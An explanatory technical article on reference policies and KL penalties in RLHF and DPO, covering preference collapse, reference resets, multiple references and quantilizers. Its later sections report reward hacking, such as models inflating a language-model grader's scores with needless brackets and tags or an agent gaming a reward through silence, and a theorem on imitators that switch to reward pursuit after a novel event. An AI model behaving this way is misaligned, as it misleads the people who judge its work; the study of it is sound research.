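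The formula describes where training should end up, but real training may stop somewhere else. *Conditioning Predictive Models* says that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain KL distance from the reference. With the penalty, the policy scores higher on the reward model at a given distance, but it is no better at doing what people actually wanted.

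### Replies the reference rarely gives

If the reference policy gives a reply zero probability, so does π*, whatever the reward, because any policy that gave the reply positive probability would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference. Similarly, in Bayesian updating, a hypothesis with zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever the evidence.

Language models normally give every possible reply some probability, however small. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that if the reference policy does this, π* does too, and presents the result as protection against collapse onto a few replies. The protection is weak, because a policy that gives one reply 99.995 per cent of the time can still give every other reply some probability.

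A tiny reference probability is not much better than zero when the penalty is strong. Suppose the reference policy gives one reply once in a million times and nearly always gives another. For π* to give both equally often, the rare reply's reward must exceed the other's by β·log(1,000,000), which is 13.8 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 a difference of 1.4 is enough, but training may still miss the rare reply, because the algorithm learns from replies sampled from the current policy and can easily run for a long time without sampling this one.

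### Preference collapse

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the second reply's reward lead of 1 in the example means that 73 per cent of people prefer it. With β = 1, an even reference gives that reply a probability of 73 per cent too. The (0.8, 0.2) reference lowers the probability to 40 per cent, so the model gives the reply that most people like less 60 per cent of the time.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, regard this as a bias in the training method because it appears even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They want the model to give replies in the same proportions as people prefer them. In one of their examples, a restaurant chain choosing between a new vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

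They call the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores a minority preference, "preference collapse". If the reference gives the first of two replies 99.9 per cent of the time, then at β = 1 the trained policy gives the second only 0.3 per cent of the time, although 73 per cent of people prefer it. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't solve the problem, because every f-divergence still compares the policy with the reference.

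To see whether real reference models are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference usually gave one reply in the pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's predicted preferences were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If each token has a probability of one half, a reply ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely.

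This makes the finding weaker evidence about opinions than it appears. A model can recommend tea in thousands of wordings, so two particular sentences about tea and coffee might have very different probabilities even if the model recommends the two drinks equally often.

### Replacing the reference with entropy

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a term to add to the reward that would make the best policy match people's preferences. They wrote down the condition that such a term must satisfy at the optimum, which gave them a differential equation. Its solution is −log π(y), apart from terms that don't affect the choice of policy. Averaged over replies, this is the entropy, so the new objective is

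E[r(y)] + H(π)

The formula no longer contains the reference policy, but the objective is the same as a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference that makes every reply equally likely. Dropping the reference is therefore a choice of baseline, and a poor one for language, because almost every string of tokens is gibberish. OPT-1.3B trained this way produced unreadable text. Its perplexity, which is low when each token is easy to predict from those before it, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty.

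Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference policy back as a filter. Replies that are likely enough under it get the entropy term, and all others get the ordinary KL penalty. Among the replies that pass the filter, the best policy still matches people's preferences.

They tested this on a public dataset with 112,000 training examples of human preferences between chat replies. To measure mismatch, they took two replies to a prompt and computed the KL divergence between the trained model's relative probabilities and the reward model's predicted preferences. A perfect match scores 0. The table shows the comparisons they highlight.

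| Model | Penalty | Mismatch | Average length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | KL | 2.23 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Entropy with filter | 1.57 | 254 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | KL | 1.16 | 110 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Entropy with filter | 0.68 | 229 | 1.71 |

The mismatch fell by 29 per cent in one model and 41 per cent in the other, but most of it remained. For comparison, a model that gives one reply 99 per cent of the time when only 20 per cent of people prefer it has a mismatch of 1.54. The replies more than doubled in length. Entropy fell even though the method rewards it, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that the filter may concentrate the model on replies that were already likely. The measure assumes the reward model's predictions are correct, so it can't show whether the trained models moved closer to what people prefer.

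Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace the loss of variety to the two jobs that β does at once. Developers usually set it between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, with an even reference, a reply that 80 per cent of people prefer appears 99.9999 per cent of the time. Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight, α, and keep β for the reference:

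E[r(y)] + α·H(π) + β·E[log π_ref(y)]

The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α)·exp(r(y)/α). With α = 1, β = 0.1 and the (0.8, 0.2) reference policy, the better reply in the example gets a probability of 70 per cent, close to the 73 per cent of people who prefer it.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the pursuit of expected reward and describes the KL term as only opposing that pressure. The two-reply table supports the second explanation for small β. In the top row, where the reference is neutral, variety returns as the penalty gets stronger. In the bottom row, a stronger penalty also brings back the reference's preference for the worse reply.

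### Bias or prior?

One reply to Xiao and colleagues is that a prior is meant to move a model away from raw preference shares. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about it but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. Xiao and colleagues accept this much, since they want a model's answers to match preference shares only on prompts with no single correct answer.

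Raw shares can also contain mistakes. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60 per cent of the time. Raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of this was probably noise. Slocum and colleagues' method worked best with α between β and 1, which still favoured the majority more than proportional shares would. They suggest that this helps as a majority vote does, by cancelling out individual errors.

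But a prior deserves weight only if it contains relevant information. The reference policy contains a lot of information about grammar and about which replies make sense, which the uniform reference lacked when it produced gibberish. Its probabilities also depend on how long a reply is and how often an opinion appeared in the training text, and neither is good evidence of what people prefer. The Bayesian reading explains how the formula uses a prior, but it doesn't show that a particular model is a good prior. Anyone who takes it literally also has to explain why β = 0.1 should count the same evidence ten times.

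### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The reference policy is still there. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so this term cancels, and the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

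σ(β·log[π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β·log[π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). DPO adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the comparisons as well as possible. The policy's implicit reward for a reply is β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which measures how much more likely the reply has become than it was under the reference.

In the example with the (0.8, 0.2) reference and β = 1, the best policy gives the two replies 59.5 and 40.5 per cent of the time. Their implicit rewards are −0.30 and 0.70, which differ by 1, as they should. The second reply has the higher implicit reward even though the policy gives it less often.

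*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that DPO training can slow down before the model favours the reply that people prefer. DPO gives a comparison more weight when the implicit rewards rank the two replies wrongly. Suppose people prefer the second reply, β is 1 and the policy currently gives each reply half the time. With an even reference, the comparison has a weight of 0.5. With the (0.8, 0.2) reference, its weight is only 0.2, because the policy has already moved a long way from the reference towards the second reply.

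If everyone prefers the second reply, the fit keeps improving as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, so in theory the reference eventually stops mattering. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that DPO tends to overfit such one-sided preferences, and that a variant called IPO counters this by aiming for a fixed gap. They also note that the implicit reward is undefined for replies the reference never gives and unreliable for those it gives very rarely. An alternative called SimPO removes the reference, scores each reply by its average log probability per token, and trains the model to score the preferred reply higher by a set margin.

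### Reversing the KL divergence

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), called "reverse KL", discourages replies that are rare under the reference. Swapping the two policies gives "forward KL", KL(π_ref‖π), which is large when the policy has almost stopped giving replies that are common under the reference, so penalising it protects old behaviour from disappearing.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the best policy under the forward penalty, which is

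π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (c − r(y))

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward now divides the reference probability instead of acting through an exponential, so replies with low rewards fade much more slowly as β falls. The table gives the share of the worse reply with the (0.8, 0.2) reference.

| Penalty | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref), reverse | 59.5% | 0.02% |
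| KL(π_ref‖π), forward | 55.3% | 7.8% |

Under the forward penalty, the policy can still put nearly all its probability on one reply if β is small enough. At β = 0.01, the worse reply's probability falls to about 0.8 per cent.

The forward penalty also does little to keep out replies that the reference almost never gives. If the example had a third reply, with a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 2, the reverse penalty at β = 1 would keep its probability to about 5 in a million, while the forward penalty would let it rise to about 40 per cent. A developer who trusts the reward model might welcome the new reply, but the reverse penalty is safer if the reward model is wrong about unfamiliar text and the reference behaves well.

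*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the forward and reverse penalties on mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and found that the reverse penalty worked better. It says the likely reason is that the forward penalty kept the model's answers more varied than was useful for mathematics.

Some papers use "forward KL" for a comparison between the trained policy and the target π* instead of the reference. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) favours this direction in principle because it pushes the policy to cover every kind of reply that is common under the target. It is hard to compute because it requires samples from π*, which nobody has before training. Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy equals π*, so a model that could represent the target exactly would have the same optimum under either. If the model can't, a policy trained with reverse KL may cover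 only some of the target's common replies, while forward KL favours covering them all.

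## Fixed, moving and multiple reference policies

The formula for the best policy works with any reference, so someone has to decide which model to use. The usual choice, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), is a snapshot of the model after supervised fine-tuning on examples of good replies and before any reinforcement learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the appeal. The snapshot already writes fluently and follows instructions, and a policy that stays close to it keeps both abilities. Developers have other options too:

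- **The pretrained model**, which has learned to continue all kinds of text but hasn't yet learned to answer requests.
- **A stronger model**, which gives better answers but may write quite differently from the model in training.
- **A distilled model**, which is a small model trained to imitate a larger one. It is cheap to run, but it may have lost some of the larger model's rarer replies.
- **The policy as it was some steps ago**, so that the reference moves as training goes on.

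Cost matters because the reference has to process every reply that the policy produces in training.

### Choosing a reference for direct preference optimisation

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, by Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), is an early study of this choice. They used DPO to train two fine-tuned models, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B, on 64,000 pairs of replies scored by GPT-4. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. The scores below are corrected for GPT-4's bias towards long answers. In this first experiment, each fine-tuned model served as its own reference.

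| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate |

Earlier projects had set β to 0.1 for both models, five to ten times the best values here. But the best value was close to the point where performance fell. With a weak penalty, training changed the probabilities of a few tokens enormously. Among common tokens, the one that ends a reply lost the most probability, so replies became longer.

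Liu and colleagues also removed the reference, which they prove is the same as adding an entropy bonus to the reward. Mistral-7B then scored 12.84 at best, and its replies were twice as long as with ordinary DPO. In a third version, which scored 13.63, the reference was the same model without the prompt, so it measured how likely a reply was on its own. Both versions did better than no training but worse than the ordinary reference at its best β.

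Finally, they tried two stronger references. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scores 20.55 on the benchmark by itself, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scores 34.40.

| Reference | Score of Mistral-7B after training | Score of Tulu-2-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Each model did best with a reference from its own family (Tulu-2-7B is descended from Llama 2). The researchers suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the model being trained, but two models and two references are weak evidence for a rule. The best result, 20.25, almost exactly matches the reference's own score, and it came with β = 1, a hundred times the best value when Mistral-7B was its own reference. Much of the gain may therefore have come from imitating the stronger model.

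### Aligning before distilling

A developer who wants a small model can distil a large one and then train the small one on human preferences, which takes less compute than the opposite order. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) argue for training the large model on preferences before distilling it. A distilled model keeps its teacher's common replies but loses rare ones. If it then serves as the reference, a lost reply is hard to recover, because training rarely samples it and the KL penalty on it is very large.

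Suppose distillation cuts a good reply's reference probability from one in a thousand to one in a million. Its reward would have to rise by β·log(1,000), or 6.9 at β = 1, for the reply to be as common as before relative to the alternatives.

Cha and Cho first tested the argument on points in a plane instead of text. The true distribution had eight clusters of points. A broad model covered six clusters, and a distilled copy covered four or three. The reward was highest at the centre of one chosen cluster. One procedure distilled the broad model and then trained the copy on the reward, while the other trained the broad model on the reward and then distilled it, so both produced equally small models. Before any reward training, the broad model placed more than twice as many points in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster copy did.

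Over 20 runs per setting, training before distillation gave higher rewards and put more points near the target. This held for two reinforcement learning algorithms and for DPO, and the distilled model still did worse when it was trained for longer. With a strong penalty, the distilled model sometimes covered more of the eight clusters by spreading its points widely, but it didn't find the target.

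They then repeated the comparison with SmolLM2 language models, using a 360-million-parameter model as the broad one and a distilled 135-million-parameter model as the narrow one. With reinforcement learning, training before distilling scored higher on reward, closeness to the target and coverage, averaged over three runs. With DPO, it scored higher on reward and closeness to the target, but distilling first kept slightly more coverage.

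The language-model test is weaker evidence about rare replies than the test with clusters. Its reward was higher for text that was likely under a third model, which the researchers had distilled from the broad model at a setting that makes common text more likely. The target was therefore text that the broad model already produced often. Training before distilling also meant training a model more than twice as large, which may have helped by itself. Every reply began from the same one-word prompt, "The", and the reward had none of the noise found in human judgements.

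### Resetting the reference

Even when a fixed reference is well chosen, the penalty grows as the policy improves and moves away from it, until the penalty holds back further improvement. A reference reset replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy, which brings the penalty back to zero. The penalty then measures only the change since the last reset, much as a penalty with the stepwise inaction baseline measures only the effect of the agent's last action.

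*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of repeatedly resetting the reference policy. Let π₀ be the original reference, and suppose each round of training reaches its best policy before the next reset.

1. The first round multiplies each reply's probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales, so π₁ is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β).
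2. The second round does the same to π₁, so π₂ is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(2r(y)/β).
3. After k rounds,

   π_k(y) = π₀(y)·exp(k·r(y)/β) / Z_k

   where Z_k makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This is also the best policy for a single round with the original reference and a penalty of β/k. In the two-reply example, the reference is (0.8, 0.2), the second reply's reward is 1 higher, and β is 1. Each round multiplies the odds of the second reply by e, or about 2.7.

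| Completed rounds | Share of the better reply | Fixed-reference penalty with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | |
| 1 | 40.5% | β = 1 |
| 2 | 64.9% | β = 0.5 |
| 3 | 83.4% | β = 0.33 |
| 10 | 99.98% | β = 0.1 |

The KL divergences in the first three rounds are 0.11, 0.12 and 0.08, or about 0.32 in total, but the policy after three rounds has a divergence of 0.93 from the original reference. The policy can therefore move far from the original reference in small steps, and a developer who resets the reference whenever progress stalls in effect lowers β. However many rounds there are, a reply with zero probability under π₀ still has zero probability under π_k.

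Some developers refresh the reference on a schedule without waiting for a round to converge. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues did this in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where they trained models to reason more briefly. Their reward favoured short answers, and a model that changed too fast could learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Using a recent version of the model as the reference slowed each change without tying the model to its original, longer style. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes another method, in which the reference is a running average of the policy's past parameters and so moves a little at every step.

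### Resets in a long training run

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA used resets to keep a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improving for about 16,000 GPU hours. The model could already reason step by step when they started. They trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with β = 0.0001.

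Training took eight consecutive runs. Near the end of the first, the model's scores on competitive programming problems fell sharply. The team reset the reference, kept the other settings the same, and the scores recovered and kept rising. They reset it again in later runs when scores stalled or the KL divergence jumped. Overall, the model improved by 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in coding, 25.1 per cent in science, 18.1 per cent in instruction following and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. Part of the logic puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format, which the original model often failed to use even on easy puzzles.

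It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the new reference. Every reset also cleared the optimiser's memory of recent updates, and later resets often came with new data, changed rewards or more sampled replies per problem. The equivalence with a weaker penalty can't account for the gains either, because at β = 0.0001 a single converged round would already multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(10,000), leaving nothing for later rounds to add. If the new reference helped, it must have done so by changing the course of training rather than its ideal endpoint.

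*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a method that gradually moves a model's reasoning into another language and resets the reference policy late in training. Removing the reset and the KL penalty together substantially reduced performance, so this experiment also doesn't show how much the reset alone contributed.

### Resets against a weaker penalty

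Ackermann and colleagues tested resets more directly. They used GRPO, which scores each reply against the average for its prompt, to train models to summarise Reddit posts. A large reward model, used in place of a human, labelled the comparisons for training a smaller reward model and later judged the finished summaries. The table shows how often the large reward model preferred the trained model's summary to the one in the dataset.

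| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets seem to do more than weaken the penalty, because no fixed β worked as well for Pythia 1B. The researchers then kept the original reference and used β in the first round, β/2 in the second, β/3 in the third and so on, which gives the same ideal policy as resets in every round. This schedule beat the fixed penalties but still did worse than resets.

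In another comparison, one run had a fixed β of 0.06 and the other had resets with β = 0.3, so their ideal policies coincide after five rounds. At about that point the two runs earned similar scores from the small reward model, but the judge rated the run with resets much higher.

They argue that the route matters when the reward model is imperfect. A reset keeps the policy near the region it found in the previous round, where the reward model was fairly accurate. A weaker penalty towards the original model leaves the policy freer to move into regions where the reward model is wrong. They also argue that such errors are often narrow peaks, where a small change to the policy loses a lot of reward. In each round for Pythia 1B, the policy first moved into a steep region and then, once the reward had levelled off, settled in a flatter one, and the reward model's error fell as it did so. Longer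 rounds also worked better, as this account predicts. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete.

The advantage did not carry over to a second task. On general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, Qwen models of three sizes scored 17.4, 27.1 and 49.2 per cent with resets, and 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8 per cent with a fixed reference. Resets also made little difference to DPO on the summarisation task. The researchers suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model with peaks to exploit.

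### Training without the penalty

Many developers who train reasoning models on checkable problems have dropped the reference policy altogether. The KL penalty slows training, and running the reference model takes extra computing time. Learning to reason at length also requires a model to move far from where it started. The penalty is less needed on these problems because a program that checks answers is harder to fool than a learned reward model.

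*Scaling Up RL* replies that this argument mostly applies to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model has to change a great deal before it reasons well, so its starting point is a poor reference. The NVIDIA team started with a model that already reasoned coherently, and found even a tiny penalty kept its answers more varied and its training more stable. Dymetman adds that without a reference, nothing in the objective favours keeping abilities that the reward doesn't test.

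Ackermann and colleagues have results relevant to this dispute. They trained Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version a program checked the answers, and in the other a small language model graded them with the correct answer in its prompt. The table gives the share of test problems that the trained models actually solved.

| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Model as judge, 0.5B model | Model as judge, 1.5B model |
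|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

These models were already fine-tuned, yet they did as well or better without the penalty when a program checked their answers. When a language model graded the answers, the larger model trained without the penalty ended up far worse than before training. The policies had learned to get higher grades by adding unnecessary brackets and tags. So the reliability of the reward seems to matter at least as much as the starting model. The comparison isn't quite fair to the penalty, because the researchers didn't tune β for these tests, and their value of 0.05 was 500 times NVIDIA's.

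Training without a KL penalty can still compare the policy with an earlier version. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* names DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero as successful reasoning methods that omit the penalty, but both still use clipping, which compares the policy with the version that sampled the latest batch of replies. In NVIDIA's settings, for instance, once an update has made a token in a good reply 1.4 times as likely as it was under that version, raising its probability further doesn't improve the training objective. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that training keeps refreshing this older policy, so the baseline limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it moves in total.

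### Several references at once

A developer who can't decide on one model could penalise distance from several:

E[r] − β·Σᵢ αᵢ·KL(π‖πᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the i-th reference, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution, where earlier work had used an approximation. Each KL term contains −log πᵢ(y), and a weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a weighted product. The separate penalties therefore act like one penalty with the combined reference

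π̂(y) = Πᵢ πᵢ(y)^αᵢ / F

where F makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a weighted geometric mean. The best policy then follows from the usual formula, with π̂ as the reference.

Suppose we combine the (0.8, 0.2) reference with a second reference of (0.5, 0.5), giving each equal weight. The combined reference is (0.67, 0.33), and at β = 1 the better reply's share rises from 40.5 to 57.6 per cent.

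The product also lets each reference rule out a reply. If the second reference never gives the better reply, that reply's combined probability is zero, and no finite reward can raise it. Similarly, the weighted Nash product is zero for any agreement that gives either person no gain. A very small probability is almost as restrictive. If the second reference gives the better reply once in a million times, the combined reference gives it 0.05 per cent of the time, and the best policy at β = 1 gives it only 0.14 per cent.

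A veto is useful if one reference reliably avoids dangerous replies. But with a veto, adding a distilled model to the references can also remove rare good replies that a broader model would have kept. Reversing the KL divergence avoids this by making the combined reference an ordinary weighted average, which gives the better reply 10 per cent of the time in the last example. However, the average keeps any reply that at least one reference gives, including dangerous ones.

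Using multiple references also requires setting their weights. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on two preference datasets, using seven references with up to 14 billion parameters. An existing method gives more weight to whichever references distinguish most sharply between the two replies in each training pair. Wu and Echarghaoui argued that this method overfits because it sets the weights with the same pair it then trains on.

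They proposed four alternatives. Two set the weights in advance from separate data, according to how sharply or how accurately each reference distinguished good replies from bad. The third set them from the previous batch of training data. The last used one reference at a time, returning more often to those that had recently helped.

All four new methods beat the existing one on the dataset where it ran properly. On the other dataset, which had longer replies, the existing method broke down numerically within five batches, and so did one of the new methods until the researchers restricted it to a single reference per batch. Surprisingly, for six of the seven candidate references, ordinary DPO with that reference alone beat every multiple-reference method on the first dataset and all but one on the second.

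Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that several references pull the model in conflicting directions. They compare a reference policy to the penalty in ridge regression, a statistical method that shrinks estimates towards zero. People use the penalty to prevent extreme estimates, not because they think zero is the right answer, and the estimates still depend mostly on the data. On this view, a reference is a check on whether the text makes sense, and one is enough.

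The earlier DPO experiments cast doubt on the idea that the choice of reference matters so little. Tulu-2-7B produced degenerate text with the Mistral reference at three of the five penalty strengths tested. The two studies also measured different things. Wu and Echarghaoui checked how often the trained model gave the preferred reply in a pair the higher probability per token, and did not judge the text it wrote. Liu and colleagues found that a model can get better at ranking replies while writing worse ones. When they lowered β from 0.01 to 0.005, the share of pairs Mistral-7B ranked correctly rose from 61 to 70 per cent, but its benchmark score fell from 16.25 to 12.36.

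### Practice in late 2026

Published papers from the second half of 2026 still describe a frozen copy of the starting model as the usual reference. Developers differ more on whether to use a reference at all. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Those decisions come from 2025 reports on openly released models, so companies may train their strongest models differently now. Researchers use moving references in work on reasoning, but the evidence for them comes mostly from models with fewer than three billion parameters. Multiple references have even less support, since the main test of them so far favoured using a single reference.

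## When staying close to the reference policy is not safe

Developers who use a reference policy usually hope that a model close to a trusted policy will also behave acceptably. How much they can rely on this depends on how they measure closeness and whether they have the trusted policy itself or only a learned copy.

### Quantilizers

The clearest guarantee comes from limiting how much more likely an agent is to take any action than the trusted policy is. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety theory group, proposed a method for this in 2015, called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests weighting the actions by how likely a person is to perform them.

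Let p(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Actions outside the best fraction get a probability of zero. The others grow by a factor of at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any harm that the utility function leaves out, with c(a) never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_p[c]/q

The designer doesn't need to know c. Suppose human traders crash the market once in a million trades. A 0.01-quantilizer will crash it at most once in 10,000 trades, while a profit-maximising agent will crash it every time if crashes are most profitable. According to MIRI, no other strategy that keeps harm this low achieves more expected utility.

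A limit on KL divergence doesn't cap the probability of individual actions the way a quantilizer does. The 0.01-quantilizer's divergence from the traders is log(100), or about 4.6. Another policy with the same divergence could crash the market 38 per cent of the time and otherwise trade as people do.

### When the quantilizer's bound fails

The bound is useful only if the base policy rarely causes harm. If people crashed the market once in 100 trades, a 0.01-quantilizer could crash it on every trade without exceeding the bound.

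Harm may also result from a combination of actions. Suppose a vault opens with a six-digit code, and the base policy enters digits at random, so it opens the vault once in a million attempts. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer to each digit always picks the highest-scoring of the ten options. If opening the vault scores highest, the agent always opens it, even though no digit is more than ten times as likely as under the base policy. Applying the quantilizer once to the whole code would limit the chance to one in 100,000, but the agent would then have to rank complete plans in advance. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

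Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identified that the guarantee also requires an upper limit on the benefits the utility function leaves out. Without that limit, hidden benefits can offset hidden harms of any size in the base policy's average. Suppose half of the base policy's actions have a hidden value of +1,000 and half have a hidden value of −1,000. The average is zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer might select exactly the harmful half.

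Carey also trained networks to copy the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. In all three, these approximate quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents that maximised the flawed reward. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in a hopping task. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

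### An imitator keeps its options open

The quantilizer's bound assumes that the designer has a safe base policy. A language model's reference policy is usually a prediction of what people would write, which may differ from what any trusted person would do.

Suppose a nurse never gives a certain overdose, but a model trained to imitate the nurse gives it 1 per cent of the time. KL(nurse‖imitator) is only about 0.01, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the nurse. Staying close to the imitator therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent stays close to the nurse, even when the imitator has a low divergence score.

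*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem remains even for an ideal imitator. The imitator assigns a weight to every computer program that might describe the trusted person's behaviour. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its initial weight, and Bayes' rule then adjusts the weights as the person acts. The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before and has a short description.

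1. Take any program that predicts the person. Write a second version that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The second version needs extra code to recognise E, compute the reward and search for a good policy. Call its extra length Δ bits.
3. The second version's initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's.
4. Because E has never happened, both versions have made the same predictions so far. No evidence has favoured one over the other, so the ratio of their weights hasn't changed.
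5. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its probability to programs that now pursue reward. An agent can switch to that behaviour at a KL cost of at most Δ bits.

The extra length is

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the utility function, and d is a small constant for the search code. The search also needs the number vξ, which is the target reward v times the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far.

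The limit on the KL divergence from switching applies to the agent's whole remaining life, not to each action. If Δ were 200 bits, the switch would add at most 139 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Over a million actions, that is about 0.00014 nats per action. An agent with no urgent task could imitate people, adding no KL divergence, until something new happened, and then switch.

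More training data helps very little, because Δ doesn't depend directly on the amount of data. The simplest event that hasn't yet occurred does become more complex with experience, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

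The theorem shows that a policy can earn high reward while staying close to the reference policy. Concluding that such a policy is harmful requires a further assumption, that the reward is imperfect and nearly maximising it would be dangerous, for example because the agent could take control of its own reward. The ideal imitator is also impossible to compute, so experiments are needed to test whether real models behave like it.

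### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model then close to the state of the art. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate model scored the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive they were, and these scores were the agent's reward. The reference policy was Mixtral writing the teacher's lines.

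The agent was designed so that it couldn't exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't force silence every time, but it still used most of its budget trying.

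Most of the agent's KL divergence came from the first few turns. After several empty replies, Mixtral itself gave a high probability to further ones, so continuing to send them added little KL. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the KL budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. A policy can therefore have a low average KL per token and still behave completely differently from the reference policy.

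GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the one from the less heavily optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral over the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

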